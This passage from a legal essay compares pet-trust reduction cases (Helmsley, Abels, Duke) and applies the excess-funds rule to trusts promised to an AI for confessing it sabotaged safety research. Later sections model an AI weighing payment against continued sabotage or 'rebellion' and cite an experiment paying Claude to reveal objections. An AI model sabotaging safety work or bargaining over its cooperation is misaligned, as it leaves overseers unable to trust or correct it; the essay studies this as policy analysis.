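Under Aflatooni's proposed compromise, a court could reduce a trust only if the owner made a clear mistake, circumstances changed unexpectedly, or the reduction would save tax in a way that furthered the owner's plans. The court would also have to find that the reduction would not substantially harm the animal, and it could not replace the owner's standard of care with a lower one.

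The harm test alone, which Massachusetts already uses, could change the result for Biscuit. A judge who has to consider a long life and a serious illness would have a reason to start from the $9,040 surplus in the last row of the table instead of the $39,995 surplus in the first. Massachusetts also requires the surplus to be substantial, and the judge might decide that $9,040 out of $60,000 is too little to justify a cut.

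## The Helmsley reduction and the refusal in Abels

A court has to decide what the settlor's money was supposed to buy before it can find a surplus. Two New York judges applying the same statute to this question reached opposite results. In 2008 one took $10 million out of the trust Leona Helmsley had left for her dog, and in 2014 the other refused to reduce a trust for two cats. A court asked to cut an AI's trust would have few other decisions to consult.

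### Leona Helmsley's dog

Helmsley built a New York hotel and property business with her husband, Harry, and went to prison for tax evasion. She died on August 20, 2007, aged 87. Press reports estimated her fortune at $5 billion to $8 billion, most of which went to a charitable trust. She also set aside $12 million for Trouble, her white Maltese, who had once starred in advertisements for her hotels. According to The Seattle Times' *Helmsley wills her dog $12 million* (2007), this was more than any relative received, including her brother, Alvin Rosenthal, who received $10 million.

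The law professor Grossman (2008) explains in *Going to the Dogs?* that Helmsley's will left the dog, Trouble, to Rosenthal and the $12 million to a trust that Helmsley had created in July 2005. The trust's terms were private at first. Rosenthal apparently turned the dog down, and Trouble went to live in Florida with Carl Lekic, who managed the Helmsley Sandcastle Hotel in Sarasota.

### From $12 million to $2 million

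On April 30, 2008, Judge Renee Roth of the Surrogate's Court in Manhattan, which handles wills and estates, reduced the trust to $2 million. The order became public on June 16. The Real Deal's *Judge reduces inheritance for Helmsley's dog* (2008) reported that the dog's trustees had asked for the reduction. Grossman writes that the order applied New York's excess-funds clause, which allows a reduction only when the surplus is substantial.

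Lekic gave the court a budget for Trouble's care. CBS News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million* lists the items:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| **Security** | $100,000 |
| **Lekic's fee as guardian** | $60,000 |
| **Grooming** | $8,000 |
| **Medical care** | $2,500 to $18,000 |
| **Miscellaneous** | $3,000 |
| **Food** | $1,200 |
| **Total** | $174,700 to $190,200 |

The $190,000 figure in most press reports therefore includes the highest vet bills. Security and Lekic's fee account for 84% of it, and food for less than 1%.

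Lekic said that $2 million would look after Trouble "at the highest standards of care for more than 10 years", in a statement that the news agency JTA quotes from the New York Post. His arithmetic holds up:

$2,000,000 ÷ $190,200 = about 10.5 years

$2,000,000 ÷ $174,700 = about 11.4 years

Neither figure includes interest. If the fund had earned 4% a year, the rate used in the example of Nora's dog, Biscuit, it would have lasted nearly 14 years even at the higher cost.

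Lekic added that ten years was more than twice as long as Trouble, who was nine, could expect to live. His estimate gave her about five more years, which would cost $951,000 before interest. The judge left $2 million, roughly double that amount. Even if the cost of security had doubled the day after the order, the money would have lasted almost seven years.

The original $12 million would have earned $480,000 a year at 4%, two and a half times Trouble's budget, so the fund would have kept growing throughout her life. Even paying for her care from interest alone, as in *Lyon Estate*, would have required only about $4.8 million, so more than half of the original fund was surplus by any of these measures.

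Grossman thought the reduction appropriate because the statute lets judges rein in extravagant pet owners. But Judge Roth seems to have left the extravagant care in place. Trouble kept her bodyguard, her $8,000 of grooming and her salaried guardian, and lost only money that nobody had planned to spend on her. Glassman, who opens her case against the excess-funds clause with Helmsley, objects that the court defeated the wishes of a woman who could afford the best lawyers. The court did override Helmsley's choice of sum, but the reports give no sign that it lowered the standard of care.

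### Who argued for Trouble

None of the reports mentions an enforcer for Trouble, or anyone like the guardian ad litem that the chimpanzees' trustees requested in *Fouts*. Most of the people who took part had a reason to welcome the reduction.

The $10 million went to Helmsley's charitable trust. That trust was due to receive whatever remained of her estate, and the people who ran it were also the executors of her will (Webber, 2009, *Matter of Helmsley*). The state attorney general's office also approved the arrangement, but that office represents charities, and a charity was about to gain the money.

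Lekic came closest to being Trouble's advocate. He knew what she needed, and dvm360's *Dog loses $10 million in inheritance* (2008) reports that he said in an affidavit that $2 million was enough. The smaller fund would still cover his $60,000 annual fee for looking after her, so he had little reason to fight for money he didn't expect either of them to use.

An independent enforcer could have questioned the five-year estimate or asked for a larger reserve. Given how much the trust held, a good argument might have kept another million or two in it for Trouble, but probably not the whole $12 million.

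### The grandchildren's settlement

Helmsley left nothing to two of her four grandchildren "for reasons which are known to them". Soon after her lawyers filed the will on August 27, 2007, the pair hired an experienced estate litigator, Peter Valente. According to *Oh Leona!* (Nass, 2008), they claimed that Helmsley had lacked testamentary capacity, the mental ability the law requires to make a will.

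The case never reached a trial. Craig Panzirer received $4 million and Meegan Panzirer Wesolko $2 million, according to Fox News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million of Trust Fund* (2015). ABA Journal's *Judge Cuts $10M from Leona Helmsley's $12M Bequest to Dog* adds that they recovered their legal fees. Grossman saw no sign that their claim was valid and called the payment a "nuisance value compromise", meaning that the estate paid to end the dispute.

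News of the settlement and of the cut to Trouble's inheritance came out on the same day, and some outlets merged the two stories. Reuters' *NY magnate leaves billions to dogs* reported that the court made the cut because Helmsley was mentally unfit when she made her will. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that the judge ruled her incompetent and divided the dog's $10 million between charity and the grandchildren. After Trouble's death, the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald repeated that a judge had agreed Helmsley was incompetent.

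The record doesn't support these accounts. The grandchildren alleged incompetence and then settled, so no judge had to rule on the claim. The Surrogate's Court also admitted the will to probate, accepting it as valid. If Helmsley had been incompetent when she signed it, the whole will would have been open to attack, including the gifts to her brother and to charity.

The payments don't match the merged story either. CBS News reported that the full $10 million went to the charitable foundation, so the grandchildren's $6 million must have come from somewhere else in the estate. If it came out of the foundation's share, the foundation still gained about $4 million, before legal fees.

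### The wrong opinion

The reduction is usually cited as 2009 NY Slip Op 52802(U), but that decision concerns only the charitable trust and does not mention Trouble. Judge Troy Webber signed it on February 18, 2009, almost ten months after Roth's order. In a 2004 mission statement, Helmsley had told the charity's trustees to make grants for the care of dogs and for other charitable activities of their choice. Webber held that the trust document let them spend the money on any charitable purpose, regardless of the mission statement.

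ABA Journal's *Does Helmsley Fortune Go to the Dogs?* pointed out at the time that Webber's ruling did not change the dog's $2 million. But Animal People's *Death of Leona Helmsley's dog "Trouble" is disclosed* (2011) mistakenly credits Webber with the reduction, and the judge in *Abels* cited the 2009 opinion as if it were the order that cut the trust.

Roth's order does not seem to appear in any published law report. It is probably in the Surrogate's Court file on Helmsley's estate, number 2968/2007. The public accounts come mainly from newspapers, many of them relying on the New York Post, and none reproduces Roth's reasoning. Roth may have tested Lekic's budget line by line, or may have approved a figure that the trustees and the attorney general had already accepted. Fox News describes the reduction as part of a deal, which makes the second more likely.

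### What Trouble's care really cost

Trouble seems to have lived on less than Lekic predicted. The Real Deal's *R.I.P. Trouble, Helmsley's millionaire pooch* (2011), relying on the Daily News, puts her expenses at $100,000 a year. Grooming and food cost the same as in the 2008 budget, and the remaining $90,800 went to Lekic's salary and a full-time guard, for which the budget had allowed $160,000. The guard had some justification, because the charitable trust had received between 20 and 30 threats to kill or kidnap the dog.

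Trouble died on December 13, 2010, two years and seven and a half months after the order. She was 12, blind and in poor health. Her care over that period cost about $262,000 at $100,000 a year, and would have cost about $498,000 at the full budgeted rate. So at least $1.5 million of the $2 million was probably left, if taxes and trustees' fees did not exceed the investment returns.

The charitable trust's spokeswoman, Eileen Sullivan, would not disclose the exact amount but said the remainder had gone to the charitable trust, according to CBS News' *"Trouble", Leona Helmsley's millionaire heir dog, dies*.

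In hindsight, the reduction made little difference to anyone. Trouble never came close to needing the $10 million. The charity got the money two or three years sooner than it otherwise might have, but the sum was at most 0.2% of a fortune of at least $5 billion.

Helmsley had directed that Trouble be buried beside her in the family mausoleum, for which she left a separate $3 million, but this did not happen. Sullivan said that the dog's remains had gone to a crematorium and were in private hands.

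### Two cats in New Rochelle

Lenore Abels and her husband, Joel, lived in New Rochelle, New York. The one daughter mentioned in the case died in 2000 at age 46. In February 2003, Lenore signed a will that gave $115,000 to animal charities and left the rest of her property in trust for Joel. If he died before her, most of it would support her cats.

Her instructions were for her housekeeper, Eugenia Chodnicka, to stay in the house and look after the cats for a salary of $35,000 a year and a yearly bonus of $5,000. The trustees would also pay for the upkeep of the house and the cats' expenses. When the last cat died, they would sell the house, give Chodnicka another $50,000 and divide what remained among 33 animal charities.

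Joel died on January 24, 2007, and Abels died sixteen days later. Her executors, Richard Copland and Michael Maino, filed an inventory that valued her estate at $4,761,346, including $1 million for the house. They never transferred the money to the trustees. Instead they paid for Chodnicka and the cats directly from the estate for about seven years.

Two cats, Gindy and Poke-A-Dot, were still alive when Copland asked the Surrogate's Court in Westchester County to reduce the trust. He gave their ages as seven and nine and assumed that each would live to between 12 and 18. He wanted permission to sell the house, which he said needed major repairs, and to move Chodnicka and the cats somewhere cheaper. According to the opinion published by New York Courts, he proposed either of two amounts for the trust:

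- $440,000
- $1,000,000 minus the $628,000 already spent, or $372,000

The $440,000 equals Chodnicka's $40,000 annual pay for eleven years, the longest Copland expected either cat to live. It leaves nothing for a house, food or vets. If the $628,000 covered no more than seven years, the executors had been spending at least $90,000 a year on average. At that rate, without interest, $440,000 would last less than five years and $372,000 just over four, while Copland's low estimate was that Gindy would live five more years. Those amounts could be enough only if the cats and their housekeeper lived more cheaply than Abels had intended.

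Copland argued that everyone would gain, because the 33 charities would receive most of their money at once and the estate might qualify for a charitable deduction that lowered its tax bill. Maino supported him. Four of the charities, including People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), complained that they could not tell what would be left for them because Copland had not set out the estate's debts or filed its tax returns. They asked the judge to decide.

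Chodnicka opposed the petition. She denied having agreed to move, and suggested that the executors wanted a smaller pet trust to help resolve the tax problems they had caused by filing returns late. At a conference with the court, somebody proposed that she return to Poland with the cats.

### Why the court refused

On June 27, 2014, Judge Anthony Scarpino rejected every part of the petition, holding that it "casts aside the decedent's wishes". Abels had decided who would care for her cats, where they would live and what their carer would earn, and Scarpino thought Copland was asking him to rewrite her will.

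Scarpino also thought that the will put the cats ahead of the charities. Abels knew how to give money to charity immediately, because she had done so with the $115,000, of which $25,000 went to PETA. She could have picked a cheaper way to look after her pets, or paid the charities before the last cat died, but she did neither. Scarpino added that the purpose of New York's statute was to give owners certainty about their animals' care.

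He also found the petition speculative. Copland could not guarantee how long the cats would live or what another home would cost. The court had not established what the estate owned and owed, and the tax authorities might refuse the deduction because the estate's return was seven years late. If the cats lived longer than Copland expected, Chodnicka might have to pay costs that Abels never meant her to pay.

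Copland relied on *Helmsley*, but Scarpino thought the facts were very different. Helmsley had put more money in the trust than her plans for Trouble required, and the person who asked for the reduction did not want to change those plans, whereas Copland's reduction depended on changing Abels's plans.

This distinction is sound, but some of Scarpino's other reasoning is broader than necessary. If the timing of the charities' gifts decides the case, a court could rarely release a surplus early, because most owners who name a charity want it to wait until the animal dies. *Helmsley* would then be hard to defend. It makes more sense to treat the timing as evidence of how much Abels valued the cats' care, and to treat the threat to that care as the reason for the refusal.

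A different petition might have done better. Subtracting the house, the $115,000 for charities and the $628,000 already spent from the $4.76 million inventory leaves about $3 million. Eleven more years at $90,000 a year would use $990,000 of that, and Chodnicka's final bonus another $50,000. Nearly $2 million would remain, before taxes, debts and investment returns, and none of the cats would have to move. Copland claimed that the estate had been worth only $3.6 million, but even on his valuation more than $1 million would be left.

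Unpaid taxes and penalties might have used up much of that, and Scarpino had no reliable accounts. Still, nobody asked him to keep the house, keep Chodnicka on her full salary and release only the remainder, so *Abels* does not show how he would have ruled on that request.

### Doris Duke's dog

Scarpino found *Abels* closer to *Matter of Duke*, a 1997 decision about the tobacco heiress Doris Duke, who died in 1993 and left $100,000 in trust for her dog. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *At Long Last, a Legacy* (1997) identifies the dog as Minnie. Duke left most of her fortune to a charitable foundation, which had $1.25 billion by 1997 and went to court over Minnie's trust.

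The foundation argued that the trust was invalid. The foundation would save tax and other costs if it won, and two other Duke foundations were willing to take the dog. The court, as Scarpino quotes it, replied that such advantages "cannot justify invalidating an otherwise proper disposition".

*Duke* is weaker support than Scarpino suggests, because the foundation was trying to destroy the trust, not reduce it, and a judge can uphold a trust and still find that it holds too much. Scarpino also thought the case for Abels's cats was even stronger because *Duke* came before New York's pet-trust statute. But the decision dates from August 1997, and the legislature passed the original statute in 1996. He may have been thinking of Duke's death, which did come first. *Duke* is most useful for its answer to the argument that an animal could live just as well on someone else's budget.

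### Measuring excess by the settlor's plan

Together these cases support the view that a court should measure excess against the care the settlor specified, not against the cheapest adequate care. Under that approach, a dog walker's wages would count in Biscuit's budget. A judge can ask whether the fund is larger than the plan needs, but cannot create a surplus by choosing a cheaper plan.

| | *Helmsley* (2008) | *Abels* (2014) | *Duke* (1997) |
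|---|---|---|---|
| **Money involved** | $12 million trust | Estate inventoried at $4.76 million | $100,000 trust |
| **Who wanted the change** | The dog's trustees | The executors | The foundation due to receive most of the estate |
| **Known opposition** | None | The housekeeper | The estate |
| **Effect on the animal's care** | None reported | The cats and housekeeper would move | Another foundation would take the dog |
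| **Result** | Reduced to $2 million | No reduction | Trust upheld |

Under this rule, the cost of care includes a $100,000-a-year guard for a dog and a house for two cats. An owner who leaves a large sum without explaining it is in a weaker position, because the judge must rely on someone else's estimate of what the animal needs. In *Helmsley*, the judge relied on a generous estimate from the caretaker.

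The table also suggests that the caretakers' own interests, rather than principle, could explain the different results. Lekic, who would keep his fee if the court reduced Trouble's trust, supported the reduction. Chodnicka, who stood to lose her home, opposed the reduction in Abels. Neither case had a known enforcer, so the animals depended on whether their caretaker's interests happened to match their own.

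Older cases do not always follow the rule. In *Lyon Estate*, Eppinger based the animals' costs on a small part of the farm where they lived. The Pennsylvania courts went further in *Palethorp's Estate*, as *Dreisbach Estate* recounts. The will left $150,000 to maintain a family burial plot and to pay somebody to look after it and show visitors where it was. Judge Dallett struck out the job of caretaker and guide, then found the sum excessive for maintaining the plot. The state's Supreme Court reduced the fund to $10,000.

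Under Dallett's approach, a court could avoid the rule in *Abels* by first holding part of the settlor's plan invalid. The money for that part then becomes surplus, even though the settlor specified exactly how to spend it.

A court may also change a plan for the animals' welfare rather than to reduce excess funds. Nancy Sauer of Florida left money and a $2.5 million house for her seven Persian cats, and a friend said the house was not to be sold until the last cat died. Their only human company was someone who came each day to feed them. After about six months, a probate judge decided that the cats should not stay in an empty house and sent them to the Humane Society of Tampa Bay, according to Scripps News' *Florida woman leaves mansion inheritance to her cats*. Copland could not argue that Gindy and Poke-A-Dot lacked human company, because Chodnicka lived with them.

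### Few decisions to rely on

Very little case law supports the rule. Scarpino's opinion is the only one of the three that explains how to apply New York's excess-funds clause, and it comes from a trial-level court, so judges elsewhere need not follow it. He took his account of *Helmsley* from an unpublished order that nobody is known to have opposed, and he cited the wrong opinion for it. *Duke* did not involve a reduction.

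No court appears to have reduced a pet trust under such a clause in any later reported case. Lawyers still teach the subject from the same two cases. *Why Courts Cut $12 million Pet Trust* (Murray, 2026), an April 2026 podcast episode on overfunded pet trusts, compares *Helmsley* with *Abels* and describes them as decisions from the same year, though they were six years apart. It also contrasts Helmsley's $12 million trust with a "$4.7 million pet trust", but that figure was the value of Abels's whole estate, and her executors had not yet put any money into the trust.

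Some courts may have approved reductions without publishing an opinion, as Roth seems to have done. A trustee, a charity and a caretaker who agree on a figure have little reason to appeal, and the animal cannot. The published cases may therefore make reductions look rarer and more carefully argued than they are.

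## What the excess test would do to money promised to an AI

Suppose a developer puts $10 million in trust for an AI that has agreed to reveal how it sabotaged safety research. A few years later, someone asks a court to release the surplus. Under the version of section 409 published by the Maine Legislature, the judge must decide whether the fund "exceeds the amount required for the intended use". For a dog, the judge can start with food, vet bills and life expectancy, but the amount an AI requires could be a few thousand dollars or the whole $10 million, depending on the purpose stated in the trust document.

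### The cost of keeping a model running

Suppose the document says the money is for storing the model's weights and running it for fifteen minutes a day so that it can think over its values. As an example of the size, the published weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are 405 billion numbers, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The prices in this example are round figures for illustration. Storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, and the trustee keeps three copies in different places. A server powerful enough to run the model costs $30 an hour.

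Storage: 3 × 810 × $0.02 × 12 = $583 a year

Running: 0.25 × 365 × $30 = $2,738 a year

The total is $3,321 a year. If the trust earns 4%, it needs about $46,600 today to pay that bill for 21 years. A judge who rounded this up to $50,000 would leave about one year's costs in reserve and release the other $9.95 million. Even a judge who doubled the estimate, as the court roughly did for Helmsley's dog, would leave less than 1% of the fund in the trust.

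Storage is cheap, so the result depends mainly on how long the model runs.

| Intended use | Cost per year | Needed today for 21 years | Surplus from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Store three copies** | $583 | $8,200 | $9.99 million |
| **Store them and run the model 15 minutes a day** | $3,321 | $46,600 | $9.95 million |
| **Store them and run one server all day** | $263,383 | $3.70 million | $6.30 million |
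| **Store them and run three servers all day** | $788,983 | $11.07 million | None |

The same $10 million is more than 200 times the amount needed for the fifteen-minute plan, but too little for three servers. If the money's purpose were written only as "to run the model", the judge would have to choose between these rows.

Vet bills tend to rise over time, but computing may get cheaper. If the price of renting the server fell by 10% a year, running it all day for 21 years would cost about $1.8 million instead of $3.7 million. Someone could wait for prices to fall and then ask a court to reduce the trust's funding.

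### Uses with no natural limit

Other uses have no obvious spending limit. A charity that fights malaria could put $10 million to good use, and then another $10 million. Besides donations, Stastny and colleagues mention running copies of the AI with particular inputs and launching von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves.

Section 409 seems to allow this kind of trust. The Colorado Bar Association's *Uniform Trust Code* (2005), a committee's report on adopting the model law, reprints the official comment on section 409, which gives the example of money for "such objects of benevolence as the trustee might select". A very similar gift failed in *Morice*, but the gift in the example is valid under section 409. The intended use of such a gift is giving money away, so if the developer meant the trustee to give away the whole fund, that use requires the whole fund.

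The excess-funds clause would still apply to trusts with measurable costs, such as the upkeep of a grave or fifteen minutes of computing a day.

A document that allows both computing and donations is a harder case. Someone who wants the surplus would argue that the trust needs money only for the computing, because the donations are optional. Under the rule in *Abels*, a judge should not create a surplus by picking the cheaper part of the settlor's plan. But Abels had left detailed instructions, while an AI's trustees might not choose a use for many years. A judge asked to reduce the trust before they choose could refuse the request as speculative, as Scarpino did in *Abels*, or could count only the costs that are already provable.

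A judge could also object to the use itself. According to the official comment on section 404, a "frivolous or capricious" purpose is contrary to public policy. Transformer mentions anecdotal evidence that Claude, when free to use tokens (the units of text a model processes) as it likes, draws fractals such as Mandelbrot sets. If a trust set aside $10 million for fractals, a judge might first hold that purpose invalid and then treat the money as surplus, much as Dallett did with the grave's caretaker in *Palethorp's Estate*.

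### What AIs have been offered so far

Real offers give some idea of what an AI might ask for, though they have been tiny. In January 2025, Greenblatt and Fish described their test of Claude 3 Opus, which included an offer of money if the model revealed that it strongly objected to its instructions. Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, would have at least $2,000 to spend on the model's interests. Each further copy of the model that objected would add half as much as the one before:

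$2,000 + $1,000 + $500 + … = $4,000

The offer therefore had a limit of $4,000, and the model could read about the limit before deciding.

Fish held follow-up conversations with seven of the copies. The model mostly asked him to support causes related to the values it thought it had been told to violate, or projects to develop AI safely. He gave $2,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the model had named as its preferred organisation for safe AI development. He also gave $1,500 to a fund for animal charities and $500 to a global development fund, which stood in for requests about vaccines, elderly people and other human causes.

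All these causes could have used more money. But in one conversation, when asked about the budget, the model said, "I do not actually have any interests or needs that require a budget". A lawyer seeking the surplus from an AI's trust could cite a statement like that. It should not settle the case, because the test in section 409 is what the intended use requires, and a donation can require money even if the AI needs nothing for itself.

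The model also proposed more complicated projects, such as running a research programme or organising a workshop. Fish asked for something simpler. That was sensible with $4,000, but a trustee who did the same with $10 million might turn an expensive purpose into a cheap one and create a surplus.

Greenblatt suggests that the money may have made so little difference because $2,000 was not enough, or because Claude does not care much about resources. A low offer might even have made the deal less attractive by implying that the company did not take the model's preferences seriously. He thinks future AIs may care more about money.

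A later offer was much smaller. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for people on the company's Slack without checking with them before closing a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market but meant people to exchange the goods in only one. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that one agent said its human had let it buy itself a gift for under $5. Earlier, Claude had $1,000 to run a vending kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices, and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, but that money was for the business and was not payment to Claude.

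When Transformer's reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it might want from a deal, it ranked human credibility above tangible rewards, but added that it could not vouch for its own wants. If that answer is any guide, a developer that kept a promise of $4,000 might impress a model more than one that promised $10 million and later asked a court for most of it back.

### How a possible cut changes the bargain

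An AI deciding whether to confess has to consider what it will actually receive. Let V be the promised sum and C the amount left after a cut. The AI thinks there is a probability p that the humans will pay at all, and a probability q that a court will have cut the payment from V to C. If every dollar is worth the same to the AI, the offer is worth

p × [(1 − q)V + qC]

Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.5, V is $10 million and C is $50,000. Then the offer is worth

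0.8 × [0.5 × $10,000,000 + 0.5 × $50,000] = $4.02 million

Without the risk of a cut, the offer would be worth $8 million. The difference could decide whether there is a deal. An AI that thinks continuing its sabotage is worth $5 million would accept the $8 million offer and reject the $4.02 million one. The probabilities are illustrative, since no reported case shows how often a court would cut an AI's trust.

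The risk of a cut reduces the value of the offer by p × q × (V − C), so the AI loses less when the purpose costs more. If the trust has to keep one server running all day, C is about $3.7 million and the offer is worth $5.48 million. If the purpose requires the whole fund, C equals V and the AI loses nothing.

The developer could instead double the promised fund to $20 million, which would bring the offer's value back to $8.02 million if nothing else changed. But a larger fund leaves a larger surplus, which gives people more reason to go to court.

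| Promised sum | Chance of a cut to $50,000 | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **$10 million** | None | $8.00 million |
| **$10 million** | 50% | $4.02 million |
| **$20 million** | 50% | $8.02 million |
| **$20 million** | 75% | $4.03 million |

If doubling the promise raises the chance of a cut from 50% to 75%, the developer gains almost nothing. If the AI also found the larger promise harder to believe, p would fall as well.

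A court's reduction matters much less to an AI that is satisfied with $50,000. Forethought's example of a risk-averse AI is an extreme case, because under its formula $50,000 is worth practically as much as unlimited wealth. With an 80% chance of payment, that AI values the deal at 0.8 whether or not a court cuts the fund, and it values rebellion at only 0.5.

It would still matter to the AI if a court cut the money to nothing. Suppose the money is only for running the model, and the developer deletes the weights. The intended use then requires no money. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance of this, the deal is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the AI would do better to rebel.

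Today's models may not fit either calculation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not, in theory, change how anyone plays, but it changed the models' cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt.

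When no payoff shown was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Claude and Gemini reversed this pattern at larger scales. So a developer cannot assume that a model will respond to $10 million as the formula predicts. The formula is a better guide to the capable, strategic AIs that Stastny and colleagues have in mind, which would have reason to work out what a promise is worth.

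### The developer could get its money back

Unless the trust document provides otherwise, the surplus under section 409 goes to the settlor, "if then living", and otherwise to the settlor's successors in interest. A court would probably treat a company that still exists as "living", because a company still in business normally has no successors in interest.

In the $10 million example, the developer would therefore get $9.95 million back. It would have paid $50,000 for the AI's confession, or 0.5% of what it had promised.

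This conflict of interest did not arise in the main pet-trust cases. Leona Helmsley, Florence Lyon and Lenore Abels were all dead when someone asked to reduce the money for their animals, and charities stood to gain. None of these owners could promise an animal money, get something in return and then collect the surplus.

The developer would also have some control over the size of the surplus. It knows what the model costs to run, and the trustee may have to rent computing time from it. If the developer offered to store the weights for free, as Anthropic in effect already does, a trust that paid only for storage would need no money. The rule in *Abels* might not prevent this, because free storage would carry out the settlor's plan exactly.

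Letting the trustee choose the purpose creates another risk, because a trustee who wanted to please the developer could choose cheap storage and then ask the court to release the rest of the money.

The excess test makes a large promise less informative. Normally, setting aside $10 million shows that a developer is serious, because the developer gives up the use of the money. If the developer expects to recover whatever the AI does not "need", a promise of $100 million may cost it little more than a promise of $10 million. To judge the promise, the AI would have to study the trust document as closely as the amount.

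A developer that expects to make more deals has a reason not to ask for the surplus. News of the case could end up in the training data of later models, which might then refuse the developer's offers. Stastny and colleagues hope training data will have the opposite effect, by teaching models that a foundation exists to pay AIs. But a bankrupt developer's creditors would have no future deals to protect, so they would have good reason to go to court for $9.95 million.

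The usual objection to the excess-funds clause is that it lets a judge override the owner of the money. The Colorado committee had left the clause out of the state's existing law on pet and purpose trusts because it felt that people "should be able to do what they want" with their money. The objection means something different in an AI's trust, where the owner may be the one asking the judge to override the owner's earlier decision.

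Colorado's law at the time also let a remainder beneficiary, who receives what is left when a trust ends, enforce a pet or purpose trust. The committee wanted these beneficiaries to be able to protect their interests. If a developer kept the right to the remainder of an AI's trust, it could be one of the trust's enforcers while hoping the trustee spent as little as possible.

### Gift or payment

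The excess-funds clause makes more sense for gifts than for payments. Someone who leaves a dog far more than it can use may have misjudged the cost and might have preferred the rest to go to family. The clause's origin in the resulting trust fits this view. A developer that pays an AI $10 million for a confession gets something in return, so the AI's ability to manage on less is no reason to refund the money.

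Whether this difference would matter in law depends partly on section 102, which defines what the Trust Code covers. The Maine Legislature's *§102. Scope* follows the model text. It covers "express trusts", which people create deliberately, and does not require them to be gifts. The official comment says the Code is mainly for estate planning and other "donative" (gift) trusts, but that a trust can also come from a "bargained-for exchange", such as a divorce settlement.

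The Code's drafting history supports the broader reading. According to the Colorado committee, the January 1998 draft covered only donative trusts and excluded business trusts and employee benefits. The July draft dropped both limits, and the final version did not restore them. The comment on section 404 also says a trust is invalid if the "consideration" for creating it was illegal. Consideration is what someone gives in return for a promise, so the drafters evidently expected some trusts to involve a bargain.

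In a state that uses the model text, an AI compensation trust would fall under the Code even though it is a payment. The excess-funds clause would also apply, because section 409 makes no exception for trusts that pay for something.

Other states' trust codes cover less. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 102. Scope* limits the state's code to express trusts "of a donative nature" and court-ordered trusts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 102. Scope* excludes escrows, which could matter because Stastny and colleagues' plan relies on one. Florida wording quoted by the law firm PTM Legal excludes trusts set up mainly to pay debts, wages or employee benefits, though the legislature amended that section in 2013. In 2005, the Colorado committee proposed excluding escrows, the trusts described in the Florida wording, and other trusts used primarily for business or employment.

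Outside the Code, neither the excess-funds clause nor section 409 would apply to a trust for an AI. Unless another law filled the gap, the trust would face the old objection from *Morice* that nobody can enforce it, and the AI could lose the whole fund instead of just the surplus.

It is also unclear whether a court would treat money promised to an AI as payment. An AI cannot make a contract, so a Massachusetts judge might find that the developer received nothing in exchange for a legally binding promise. The money would then count as a gift, even if the AI had spent months doing the work. If a human representative promised the AI's cooperation in return for the $10 million, the trust would look more like one from a divorce settlement.

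Suppose a man puts $500,000 in trust for his former wife because she gave up her share of their house. He could not ask for $200,000 back on the ground that she lives cheaply. She has a right to the money and can defend it in court. An AI's enforcer would have to reach the same result through section 409, by arguing that the trust's intended use is to pay an agreed price. The amount required would then be that price, whatever the AI later spends the money on.

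That argument is weaker if the deal looks like blackmail. An AI that hid security holes and then demanded $10 million to reveal them would have caused the problem it was paid to solve. A judge might invalidate the trust because the underlying bargain was illegal, or might have less sympathy for the AI when calculating a surplus. A developer that made the first offer and set the price would find it harder to claim extortion.

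### A cap as a safeguard

Some people would welcome a rule that stops AIs from accumulating money. At 5% a year, $10 million grows to about $28 million in 21 years and about $807 million in the 90 years Arizona allows. An AI that could direct that much spending might buy large amounts of computing power, hire people or influence politics. The people affected would not have agreed to the deal that gave it the money.

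Stastny and colleagues would forbid harmful spending, but trustees may not always recognise it, especially if a capable AI proposes a series of purchases that each look harmless. A limit on the size of the fund does not depend on the trustees' judgement. It would also reduce the damage if the developer was wrong about the AI.

The excess-funds clause is a poor way to achieve this, because the amount an AI keeps would depend on how much its purpose costs, not on how dangerous that purpose is. An AI that asks for three servers all day could keep the whole $10 million, while one that asks for fifteen minutes a day would lose almost all of it. A court could also take millions from a fund for vaccines and leave $50,000 with an AI that wanted to use it for a cyberattack.

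The money might not end up anywhere safer, either. By default, the surplus goes back to the developer, which could use it to train a more powerful model.

A cap that everyone knows about before the deal would do less harm. The $4,000 limit in Greenblatt and Fish's offer worked this way, and Crawford's proposed cap on purpose trusts would too if it applied only to new trusts. In the earlier calculation, $10 million with a 50% risk of a cut was worth $4.02 million to the AI. A promise of $6 million with no such risk would be worth 0.8 × $6 million, or $4.8 million, so the AI would have a better offer even though the trust would start with $4 million less.

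## Ways to protect the promised sum

A developer can lower the risk that a court will reduce the promised sum by drafting the trust carefully, choosing another state's law, or paying a person instead of creating a trust for a non-human. Each method has gaps that a developer could use to get its money back.

### Writing the purpose as a budget

The trust document should describe a use for all the money. A detailed plan is safer than a general purpose such as "to run the model", because the judge in *Abels* refused to replace the owner's instructions with cheaper ones.

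Listing machines and hours is not enough, because falling computing prices could still create a surplus. The developer could avoid this by fixing the amount the trustee spends each year. If $10 million earns 4% a year, the trustee can spend it evenly over 21 years at

$10,000,000 × 0.04 / (1 − 1.04^(−21)) = about $712,800 a year

At $30 an hour, this budget pays for storing the weights and running about 2.7 servers all day. If the price halved, it would pay for about 5.4 servers, and the trust would still need the whole fund. The trust document should also direct the trustee to spend any investment returns above 4% on the same use.

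For a confession, the document could instead state that the intended use is to pay an agreed price of $10 million, and attach the agreement. Stating that the developer knows the sum is large would help less, because a court can release a surplus even if the settlor made no mistake.

A judge could still hold part of a detailed plan invalid, as in *Palethorp's Estate*. A strict budget also limits an AI that later wants something else. The document could make the computing budget the default and let the trustee switch to donations if the AI asks, as long as the donations also use the whole fund.

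### Naming someone else to receive a surplus

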